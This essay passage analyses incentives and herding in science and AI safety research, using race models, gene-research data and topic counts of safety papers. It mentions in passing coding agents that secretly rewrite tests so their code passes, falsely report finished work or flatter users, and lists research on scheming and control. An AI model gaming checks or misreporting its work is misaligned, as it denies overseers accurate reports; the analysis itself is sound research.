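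In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. As Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026), a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

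In this model, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but less safe when there are many. A firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly can also persuade its rivals to slow down.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure why companies hurry. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their compute to use for capability research. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but gives safety researchers less time to learn how to prevent a catastrophe.

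Gan asks how much a one-month delay would have to lower the cumulative hazard before a lab accepted it. If the three labs had to move at a common pace, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset getting their profits later. A lab that chooses its own pace would require 0.75 points, because it bears only a third of the danger it adds. The chance of taking the prize from rivals raises the requirement by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3.

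| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choosing separately, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Both figures in the first row are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce the 18-month race. If a full-speed race instead has a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common pace lowers that chance to about 4%. In that case, the prize explains less of the difference, and each lab's disregard for the danger to the others explains more.

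Gan's model also shows how competition can reduce the value of safety research. Suppose safety research became 25% more productive. If AI labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond to the lower danger by speeding up, so it falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. Safety work is still well worth doing in this model, but a researcher who ignored the labs' response would overestimate its effect.

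All three labs in Gan's baseline spend a fixed 5% of their compute on safety, so the model explains haste better than it explains a shortage of safety work. Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models are more relevant to the shortage because the firms in them choose how much safety to give up.

Racing is not inevitable, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed. Both pause when they are level with each other and only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but they race when they are further ahead of it. *Against racing to AGI*, which is mainly about countries, disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. It argues that catastrophic risks make racing a poor choice even for the likely winner, and that each side can influence whether the other races.

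### Why the rewards may be large enough

In all these race models, the prize depends on speed. But customers also pay for AI systems they can rely on. If a programming agent deletes files or falsely reports that it has finished, its user can switch to a competitor. The developer then loses money, so it has a reason to hire people who can prevent such failures. Competition should increase this incentive where customers can compare reliability. Gan's model leaves out this incentive because its labs gain nothing from serving customers during the race.

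Companies will pay for some alignment research. For example, they adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback to stay competitive. A researcher with similar ideas could expect good pay, a large supply of compute and hundreds of millions of users.

A lack of academic credit doesn't seem to have kept researchers away either. Safety articles in ETO's data had more citations on average than AI articles in general, and safety's share of papers at the main conferences has grown rapidly. Researchers would be unlikely to move so quickly into a field that damaged their careers. This is good evidence that safety work is not badly rewarded on average, but weaker evidence that the rewards are sufficient. If safety work were worth three times as much as other AI work, for example, it might need more researchers than slightly better citations can attract. The average is also weak evidence of how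 well work on any particular safety problem is rewarded.

Many researchers also care about the results of their work, and even a little concern can outweigh a small difference in credit. In the two-researcher example, a researcher who moves to the second problem loses 0.01 units of credit and adds 3 units of benefit to society. A researcher who cared about a unit of social benefit 1% as much as a unit of their own credit would move, and only one of the two has to care this much. If the second problem brought only 0.1 units of credit, the researcher would lose 0.4 units by moving, and would have to care about a unit of social benefit more than 13% as much as a unit of their own credit.

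The 2023 survey of researchers showed that such concern is common in AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back the tools a slowdown would require. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris article that such calls can also be self-interested, since common rules would free each company from the pressure to keep pace with the others.

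Researchers' concern about safety can make up for a small gap in credit or pay more easily than a large one. The people who care most are likely to move into the field first, so each further recruit tends to care less and need more credit or pay. Concern also works better for individuals than for companies. A researcher who accepts a less prestigious topic can usually keep working on it, but a company that falls too far behind its competitors may lose the customers who fund its safety team.

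### Which safety problems the rewards reach

The profit motive is strongest for fixing failures that customers notice quickly and blame on the developer, such as false answers, ignored instructions and agents that damage their users' files. An extra academic working on these problems may add little, because companies already have the motive and the money to fix them.

Customers can't punish failures they don't see. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) distinguishes the score an AI agent earns from what the firm's owner wants, and cites studies of coding agents in which the two diverged. An agent that secretly rewrites a test so that its code passes may look better than one that admits failure. Flattery is even harder for the market to correct, because some users enjoy it, and a company that removed it could lose customers to a rival that didn't.

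Academic credit rewards some safety work that profit does not. A researcher who shows that a popular model will deceive its user, or help with a cyberattack, has a striking result that others will cite, even if the developer would have preferred not to fund it. But researchers get more credit for first demonstrating a failure than for the slow work of finding out how often it occurs and whether a fix lasts. Repeating a rival's safety test and getting the same result brings little credit or profit.

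Companies have less incentive to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, with 1 unit falling on each of three AI companies and 97 on everyone else. A company that considered only its own losses would count 1% of the damage. Lawsuits and bad publicity can raise that share after an ordinary accident, but a court could not make a company pay for a disaster that destroyed it.

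The rewards are probably weakest for research on systems more capable than today's. Nobody buys those systems yet, it may take years to show that a result is useful, and any developer could use the result once it was published. Some of this work will become profitable as those systems get closer to being built. For example, if AI agents began to deceive the companies that use them, customers would pay for a way to detect it. But researchers might then have only months to develop methods that take years.

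## How much scientists crowd into the same topics

The models of credit and profit predict that researchers will often crowd into the same problems. A count of papers can't confirm this, because a good topic ought to attract many people. In December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, announced signs of a possible new particle. Just over two weeks later, physicists had posted 123 papers citing one of the teams, according to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*. The signs disappeared when the teams collected more data the following year. The rush may still have made sense, because a new particle would have been a major discovery and a theorist can write such a paper with little more than a laptop.

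The physicists were herding only if they joined the topic because others had, and in greater numbers than its value justified. Moving people out of a busy topic helps only in that case.

### Telling herding from good judgement

One test for crowding is to compare the attention a topic gets with a measure of its value that doesn't depend on its popularity. Citations are a poor measure because a crowded topic has more authors to cite each paper. Another test is to check whether researchers switch topics when needs or opportunities change. If they don't, habit or imitation becomes a likelier explanation than the topic's merits, although the difficulty of switching could also keep them there.

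The cleanest test would vary what researchers know about each other while keeping their problems the same. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) describes such a test, with 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to improve statistical models. The experiment varied how efficiently each group's communication network spread information. Groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions, so seeing colleagues' work sooner can narrow a search. But the participants were all working on a set problem, and nobody has run a similar experiment on how scientists choose their topics over a career. Most evidence on topic choice comes from large collections of papers, where imitation is harder to isolate.

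### Familiar and new links in biomedical chemistry

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, published in a sociology journal in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans measured how often scientists try something new. They took about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, and built a network that linked two chemicals if they appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated a link already in the literature. Another 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical that was new to the network.

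These shares hardly changed over the 25 years, even though the number of untried pairs per known link rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were not responding to the growing opportunities. But the number of untried pairs is a rough guide to opportunity, because doubling the number of chemicals roughly quadruples the possible pairs, and most of those may not be worth studying.

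Riskier papers received more citations. Papers with only familiar links averaged 8.38 citations in three years, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. But scientists also have to consider the chance of having nothing to publish. If a familiar project leads to a paper 90% of the time, a project with a new link has to lead to one more than 68% of the time to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, though they couldn't see the projects that failed. Because those projects are missing, the 85.8% probably overstates how much of scientists' effort goes into familiar links.

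Winners of 137 scientific prizes had published a larger share of new chemicals than other authors. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take as much risk as they do because they hope for exceptional recognition. Most of this conservatism could therefore come from individual caution. A scientist who needs a paper before a contract ends may choose a familiar chemical even if nobody else is working on it.

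In a second study, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) estimated how much this caution slows discovery, using a similar network built from more than 2 million papers. Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that they described a research strategy with five numbers, such as the preference for well-connected molecules. They then counted how many experiments each strategy would need to find a given proportion of the links known today. Scientists' actual strategy was far from the most efficient, and it became more conservative as fields matured, whereas the best strategies took more risks over time. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery, because other teams could avoid repeating them.

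The method counts every link equally. Working out how a known drug acts can be very useful, as Ball points out, but it adds no link to the network. The method also scores strategies only by links that scientists did eventually find, so discoveries that everyone has missed don't count. It therefore shows that a bolder search would have found the known links sooner, but not that it would have done more good.

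Two Stanford researchers made related objections in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). Daniele Fanelli noted that an observational study cannot show whether scientists chose conservative experiments because of career incentives or because those experiments made scientific sense. John Ioannidis argued that gradual progress and synthesis sometimes matter more than innovation, but he agreed that funders' review panels favour safe proposals.

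Repeated work also helps check earlier results, but how much it helps depends on who does it, because groups that share tools and collaborators may all make the same mistake. According to Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, biomedical claims are more likely to hold up when they come from decentralised communities, which have more independent teams and use more varied methods.

### Why a few genes get most of the papers

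Research on human genes offers a better test of herding, because geneticists have measures of a gene's importance that don't depend on how many people study it. Surveys of human populations and experiments show which genes the body needs most. Genome-wide studies, which scan the DNA of many people, find genes associated with diseases and other traits.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) compared these signs of importance with how much attention each gene gets in the scientific literature. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to show the signs, so researchers favour important genes. But the most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones. If each doubling of research on a gene adds about the same value, and that value is proportional to the chance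 that the gene matters, attention should differ only three- to fivefold. The actual difference is about three or four times as large.

This comparison is approximate, because an important gene may matter far more than an unimportant one, and knowledge about a gene can make the next study of it cheaper or more useful. The excess is large enough to suggest that something besides importance contributes to it, but the comparison doesn't show what.

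Stoeger and colleagues found that much of the pattern comes from which genes were once easy to study. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene and trained a model to predict how many papers had been written about it. Fifteen features were enough for fairly accurate predictions (a rank correlation of about 0.6). These included the gene's length and the amount of its protein in certain cells, which affect how easily older methods could detect it. Scientists had written about 16% of genes by 1991, and those genes accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

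Funding followed a similar pattern. Known links between genes and diseases predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.43. A model using the genes' features and the date of the first work on related genes in other species predicted it with a correlation of 0.70. Even in grant programmes meant for exploratory research, 5% of genes accounted for half the publications.

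A scientist in 1985 had good reason to start with a gene that the available methods could detect, but that reason weakens as methods improve. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* examined studies that measure thousands of genes at once. These experiments often flag little-studied genes, but researchers shift their attention to well-known ones when they summarise and write up the results, and later papers keep that focus. Difficulty detecting these genes therefore can't fully explain why they remain neglected.

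Authors may find a result about a familiar gene easier to explain, or expect reviewers to like it better. They might also lack the antibodies and other materials needed to follow up on an obscure gene. Only some of these reasons involve copying other scientists' choices, but all of them keep attention on genes that are already well studied.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a natural test of whether a new need would break the pattern. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) found that researchers had so far ignored genes identified by genome-wide Covid studies unless those genes were already well studied. The paper came out early in the pandemic, before there was much time for follow-up work, and could not yet assess how important each gene was.

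Drug companies also favour proteins near known targets. In simulations in *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023), companies tested 1,121 proteins as drug targets under the current pattern of development and 2,655 when they selected new proteins at random. But even with random selection, 110 drugs targeted the same protein, compared with 175 under the current pattern. Much of the concentration would therefore remain if companies stopped favouring proteins near known targets. Testing more proteins isn't always better, since those near a known target may be more likely to respond to drugs.

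Old priorities do change in some fields. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, followed three decades of discoveries about how genes and proteins interact in baker's yeast. Scientists tended to study important subjects earlier, and the most prominent subjects changed much more often than chance would predict. But He and Zhang also found a preference for familiar subjects, which slowed innovation. Their results and the human gene data both suggest that scientists recognise which subjects are important but let this guide their choices less than they could.

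### Large fields and leading scientists

Crowding would tend to correct itself if newcomers could easily draw attention to neglected topics, but this may become harder as a field grows. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a personal essay by an immunologist, discusses *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), in which Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 90 million papers. They found that the more papers a field produced, the harder it became for a new paper to gain citations and challenge established work.

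Researchers in a large field have more to read than they can manage, so they may rely on well-known papers. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists combined only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. They combined facts more often when the papers reporting them were close together in the citation network. Some apparent herding may therefore come from ignorance of work elsewhere, and better search tools could reduce that ignorance.

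Prominent scientists can also affect who enters a topic. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied areas of the life sciences in which a leading researcher died prematurely. After the death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the area and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

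A death doesn't make a scientific question more valuable, so this is stronger evidence of social influence than a correlation between past and present publications. The leading scientists had drawn collaborators into their areas but apparently discouraged outsiders with good ideas. A topic can therefore have too many people following one approach and too few independent researchers.

### AI research and research that uses AI

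*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the range of topics in AI research grew as deep learning, the method behind today's language models, spread to new uses. The range then levelled off and perhaps began to shrink. Companies worked on fewer topics than universities did, with more research on language, computer vision and hardware and less on health and the ethics of AI. Smaller academic institutions seemed to help preserve variety.

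Deep learning has since produced far more capable systems than most people expected, so concentrating on it was at least partly a good bet. But the best route to capable systems may not be the easiest to make safe, so deep learning's success doesn't show that researchers gave enough attention to its risks or to alternatives.

AI tools may also influence what other scientists study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI methods, from early machine learning to large language models. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project about 1.4 years earlier.

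Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They compared how widely samples of papers spread out. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than those that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call such groups of researchers "lonely crowds", who work on similar questions without building on each other's results.

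The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers, and doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have changed the overall range of topics very much yet. Hao and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect. For example, ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, although the advantages remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers.

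The narrowing more likely comes from the availability of data than from imitation. How heavily researchers used AI on a topic was related to the amount of available data, but had little to do with the topic's existing popularity or funding. Scientists with a tool that needs data will gather around the same datasets even if they never look at what colleagues are doing. Safety researchers could similarly converge on topics that are easy to study with existing tests and freely available models.

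*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that research using AI was more novel on average and had more impact, though the benefit depended on how scientists used it. Both findings can be true. If 100 teams apply a new technique to the same protein database, each paper may combine ideas in an unusual way, while the 100 papers together cover a narrower range of topics than 100 conventional ones.

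### Whether research follows need

Scientists respond to some changes in what society needs. In *Opportunities and Benefits as Determinants of the Direction of Scientific Research* (2011), the economists Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen matched biomedical papers to data on how common diseases were. They found that research shifted towards diseases that became more common, after allowing for differences in scientific opportunity. This would not happen if scientists only copied one another.

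Other evidence suggests the response is too weak to undo old imbalances. A 2015 study by Lixia Yao and colleagues, described in Nautilus, found that past allocations influenced the distribution of US biomedical resources far more than current health needs did. The conditions with the most research relative to need included several cancers, kidney failure and various heart conditions.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns changes and the other levels. Suppose one disease causes twice as much harm as another but gets half as much research. If its burden doubles and research on it rises by 50%, scientists have responded. Yet the disease now causes four times as much harm as the other and gets only three quarters as much research.

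Evans and other colleagues compared research on 111 medical conditions, and Nautilus reports that conditions common in rich countries got more attention than those found mostly in poorer ones. Scientists and their funders live mainly in rich countries, where they see some diseases and not others. AI safety could be neglected for a similar reason, since the people who would suffer from a future failure may have little influence over research today.

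### When a rush is useful

Even when scientists rush into a topic for poor reasons, they may bring the number working on it closer to the right level. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists deciding whether to leave their ordinary work and compete to solve an important problem. Entering takes some initial effort, and the priority rule applies. The model predicts that the scientists with the most skill and resources will enter, but that the number entering can be too high or too low for society.

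Suppose that all scientists are equally able and that one working alone would take five years on average to solve the problem. Entering means giving up the equivalent of 1.5 years of ordinary work, and the credit for solving the problem is worth 20 years of it. With n competitors, each scientist's expected gain is (20 − 5)/n − 1.5 years of ordinary work, because each has a 1/n chance of winning and the problem takes 5/n years on average to solve. The gain reaches zero at n = 10, so ten scientists enter.

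The best number of scientists depends on how much society values a solution and how heavily it discounts future benefits. At a discount rate of 10% a year, two scientists would be best if the solution is worth 20 years of ordinary work. They would take 2.5 years on average, compared with six months for ten, but the time saved wouldn't justify what eight more scientists would give up to enter. If the solution is worth about 300 years of work, the best number is ten. If it is worth 1,200, the best number is 20, twice as many as enter.

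Bergstrom and colleagues also consider problems with two stages. If scientists can publish the first stage separately, some may take the credit for it and leave before the harder second stage. In one example, two biologists both work on the first stage, but only the stronger one finds the second worth attempting. If neither could publish until the whole problem was solved, both would stay to the end. Separate publication makes the full solution take about 5% longer on average in this example, even though it lets everyone build on the first stage. Similarly, some safety researchers could publish a demonstration of a failure and leave before working on a fix.

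A young topic is more likely than an old one to need a rush of researchers. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), Rzhetsky explains that concentrating on a small part of the network works for new fields, where many experiments have a good chance of finding something, but becomes inefficient once the easy discoveries have been made. Some new problems also need a team, as some of Kitcher's approaches did, and imitation can bring enough people to them.

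Herding is common enough to take seriously, but it doesn't by itself predict too little AI safety research. Suppose two equally good topics begin with one researcher each, and each newcomer picks a random person already in the field and joins that person's topic. After 98 newcomers, every split from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1 is equally likely, so there is about a one in five chance that one topic has ten people or fewer. Luck in the first few choices largely determines which topic ends up small.

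If one topic starts with 10 people and another with 90, imitation alone keeps the smaller one at 10% on average, however many people join. Imitation alone would probably have left safety near the tiny share of conference papers it had in 2019. Its rapid rise since then must have had some other cause, such as new funding or much more capable models. Once the rise began, imitation could have added to it.

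Imitation may have a longer-lasting effect on which safety problems people study. Scientists still gave half their attention in 2015 to genes they had written about by 1991, long after better methods had become available. Many safety researchers entered the field soon after the first popular chatbots appeared and chose problems they could study on those systems. If later newcomers choose the same problems, the field could keep growing but still focus on the failures of early chatbots.

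## How AI safety researchers are spread across topics

The three-conference project also sorted its 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 by main topic. More than a quarter are about interpretability, and the five largest topics account for four fifths of the total.

| Topic | What researchers study | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training that pushes a model towards intended behaviour | 457 |
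| Adversarial robustness | Keeping models reliable on inputs designed to make them fail | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to harmful use | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to check AI work they couldn't judge unaided | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 55 |
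| Monitoring | Watching a running model for signs of trouble | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Failures that arise when AI systems interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of goals and decisions | 27 |
| Control | Preventing harm even from a model that tries to evade restrictions | 9 |

The other 44 papers cover policy, forecasting, biological risk, the welfare of AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

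The boundaries between topics are unclear. Silva counts 422 papers on red-teaming and 127 on adversarial robustness, whereas the three-conference project has slightly more on robustness than on red-teaming. But the two topics together make up a quarter of the papers in both datasets, so the broad distribution is more reliable than any single row. The shares of the small topics are the least certain. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together make up 4.3% of papers in the three-conference data but only 1.3% in Silva's data, which stop in 2025 and have a separate category for general tests of harm and trustworthiness.

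### Work that the conferences miss

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains and funds its own newcomers and publishes their results itself, keeping pace with the latest model releases. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says in the article that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

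Counts of conference papers miss more work on some topics than on others. Companies, nonprofits and government institutes do much of the work on dangerous capabilities, and they can publish it on their own websites. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, was the largest technical organisation in the 2025 headcount. The *Expert Survey* credits Redwood Research, a nonprofit, with developing AI control, so nine conference papers are a poor guide to how many people work on control. Researchers in agent foundations often post their results on forums. Anyone who learns how a model could help to make a biological weapon has good reason not to publish the details.

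Fellowships, in which experienced researchers supervise newcomers on short projects, give another view of the field. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), collected the projects and mentors' research streams advertised by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. Garg regards each project as a bet on where the next researchers should work. The listings show what mentors want done next, unlike conference papers, which report finished work that reviewers accepted.

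The lists include topics that rarely appear at the conferences. SPAR's *Research Projects* has 137 entries for spring 2026, including one on rules for screening synthetic DNA orders to defend against biological weapons. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists control, cybersecurity and agent foundations alongside interpretability.

Shares are harder to compare between the two kinds of source. SPAR labels one project on detecting deception inside a model as alignment, control and interpretability, whereas the conference project gives each paper one main topic. The two kinds of source also overlap, because MATS led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation. Mentors' choices therefore affect what appears at conferences a year or two later.

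### What the papers use as evidence

Almost all the safety papers in Silva's data use automated metrics. About 38% analyse the inside of a model, and 21% design attacks. Only 1.1% study people, 0.8% draw on deployed systems, and 0.4% (about nine papers) audit a system. Among ethics papers from the same conferences, 10.5% study people, 4.8% draw on deployed systems, and 4.9% audit a system. Abstracts may not mention small user studies inside longer papers, but that applies to both groups.

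Silva concludes that the field defines harm by what models do rather than whom they affect, and so overlooks harm to Black communities in particular. Researchers' access to models and data probably also explains part of the pattern. A doctoral student can test a downloadable model in an afternoon, but only the company that operates a chatbot has records of how people use it.

Some urgent questions need this scarce evidence, which scores on standard tests can't replace. Casper and Mindermann call for studies that measure how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities, and for trials that release chatbots gradually, as in medicine, to measure their effects on mental health.

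### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong, thinks most safety researchers choose problems they can make progress on and avoid the harder ones that will determine whether highly capable AI is safe. He compares the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Looking under the lamp can be sensible for the first person but not for the tenth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the keys are under the lamp and a 90% chance that they are in the dark. Each searcher under the lamp has a 50% chance of finding the keys if they are there, and each searcher in the dark has a 2% chance if they are there. The first searcher does better under the lamp, with a 5% chance of success compared with 1.8% in the dark. A third searcher under the lamp would add only 1.25 percentage points. With ten searchers,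 the best split is two under the lamp and eight in the dark, which finds the keys 21% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten search under the lamp.

Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated scientists drifted to the easier project because they couldn't see how many others were working on it. Researchers may also have personal reasons to choose easier projects. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread from May 2026, Braun argues that jobs and funding are biased against ambitious research. He expects that Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at a lab. Ambitious proposals are also hard for funders to judge because they rarely have short-term milestones.

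Imitation could add to this. A contributor to *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people copy those who are visibly doing well. On this account, interpretability attracts newcomers because its researchers seem wealthy, confident and part of a growing group, unlike those doing slow work in philosophy and mathematics. Testing this claim, which is about herding in the strict sense, would require data on why people chose their topics.

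Several people in Braun's thread disagreed with at least part of the argument. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of early research on AI control, accepted that companies push their staff towards whatever is currently important, but doubted that funding has the same bias. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants from the past year for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. The grantmaker thought this was too little, but that it put some limit on how strong the bias could be.

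A shortage of people who can judge such proposals may be a tighter constraint than money. Another contributor thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many of the ambitious ones, and that most of those people had strong opinions and their own favourite research directions.

Shlegeris also thought that ambition had led many people astray. Shlegeris believed that research on the inner mechanisms of models was probably bad for the field overall, because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. Shlegeris thought that the research's apparent ambition also made it worse, and wished that people had either taken a pragmatic approach sooner or made more careful claims.

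In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, a leading group in the field, say they have since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring their progress by experiment. According to the MATS page, Nanda chooses problems by first identifying what stands between the present and where the field wants to be when AGI arrives, then picking the obstacles that people can study on today's models. This method considers what is important before what is easy to study, but it still sets aside any important problem that today's models can't help with.

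Interpretability therefore draws criticism both as an easy option that people copy and as an overambitious project that attracted too many people. Each criticism could be true of different papers. Braun counts some interpretability work as ambitious, but not papers that apply an existing tool to a new problem or slightly improve the tool. The 657 conference papers include both kinds, and nobody has separated them.

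The best argument for working on measurable problems is that researchers soon find out when they are wrong. Braun agreed that narrow work with quick feedback is valuable, especially for newcomers. Such work can also produce tools for harder problems. Another contributor warned that trying to be ambitious can make research worse, because people ignore interesting directions that they don't yet know how to scale up. However, quick feedback helps only if the measure tracks safety. On the R-Judge benchmark, for example, a program that labelled everything unsafe would have received an encouraging score.

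### What specialists would prioritise

If researchers neglect important problems, specialists should rank some little-studied topics above the popular ones. The *Expert Survey*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ran between December 2024 and March 2025, allows a rough comparison. Of 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas. The organisers asked them to rate only areas they knew.

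Respondents rated research areas on two five-point scales. The importance scale measured whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The tractability scale measured whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The organisers multiplied the two averages to score each of the 76 areas with enough ratings. The table matches some of these areas to the conference topics, though the matches are inexact.

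| Conference topic | Share of papers | Related areas in the *Expert Survey*, with rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | Validating and applying methods (13), feature and circuit analysis (60) |
| Adversarial robustness | 13% | Defences against jailbreaks (51), robustness to small changes in input (65) |
| Scalable oversight | 7% | Debate between AI systems (32), recursive reward modelling (63) |
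| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2% | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (2), cyber (5) |
| Monitoring | 2% | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents (4) |
| Multi-agent safety | 2% | Metrics and evaluations (7), security (8) |
| Scheming and deception | 1.5% | Evaluating deception and scheming (3) |
| Agent foundations | 1% | Decision theory (53), embedded agency (59) |
| Control | 0.4% | Control mechanisms for untrusted models (15) |

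Most of the highest-ranked areas belong to topics with few conference papers. Among these small topics, agent foundations is the exception because it ranks low. The tractability question was about additional money, so the scores roughly indicate how much additional work in each area would contribute. These marginal contributions would be equal if researchers were well divided, but evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks score 20.2, while feature and circuit analysis, which traces what each part of a network computes, scores 10.9.

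The exact ranks are weak evidence because each area got only about five ratings, and different people rated different areas, so some of the gaps may reflect generous or harsh raters. Research on predicting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, but only three people gave it the maximum for importance. If a fourth had given it the minimum, it would have fallen to about fifteenth. The organisers also left out all areas in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability because too few people rated them, so the survey can't show whether Silva's criticism of the field's priorities is right.

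Specialists disagree most sharply about some of the crowded work. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Those figures mean that either five people agreed it was important and two strongly disagreed, or four agreed and three disagreed, and that nobody chose the middle of the scale. The nine people who rated the monitoring of AI agents agreed much more closely, with a variance of 0.50. The five areas with the most agreement all involve evaluation, monitoring, detection or security.

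The survey only partly supports the case for more ambitious work. Braun's examples of such work include agent foundations and deep learning theory, but the theoretical foundations of deep learning ranked 68th. The question about two years and $10 million puts slow research at a disadvantage, but respondents also rated the importance of deep learning theory at only 2.67 out of 5. They rated some other hard problems as more important. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer, averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Securing the software supply chain for AI scored 4.57 and 3.00. Problems like these might justify a larger and longer programme, even though they rank low for a small grant.

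Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement among the contributors to their 2026 agenda. Like the survey's respondents, the contributors want better evaluations of cyber and biological capabilities and more work on models that undermine oversight. But they list priorities without ranking them, so people who would spend the next million dollars differently can still endorse the same list. The agenda also identifies areas where more research may not be the main need, such as child sexual abuse material and other image-based abuse. Casper and Mindermann consider the science there comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards and safeguards that people can't easily remove.

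### Herding or reasonable bets

The mix of topics has changed too quickly for researchers to be simply locked into established ones. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Papers on monitoring, scheming and dangerous capabilities, which had been almost absent, then began to appear. Research on human genes, by contrast, stayed concentrated on the same genes for decades. Google DeepMind's change of direction also suggests that established teams will leave an approach when its results disappoint them.

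A shared funder could lead researchers to choose topics that are too similar, even if they never copied one another. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. But those 120 are only about 5% of the papers, so one funder's preferences can't directly explain the overall mix of topics.

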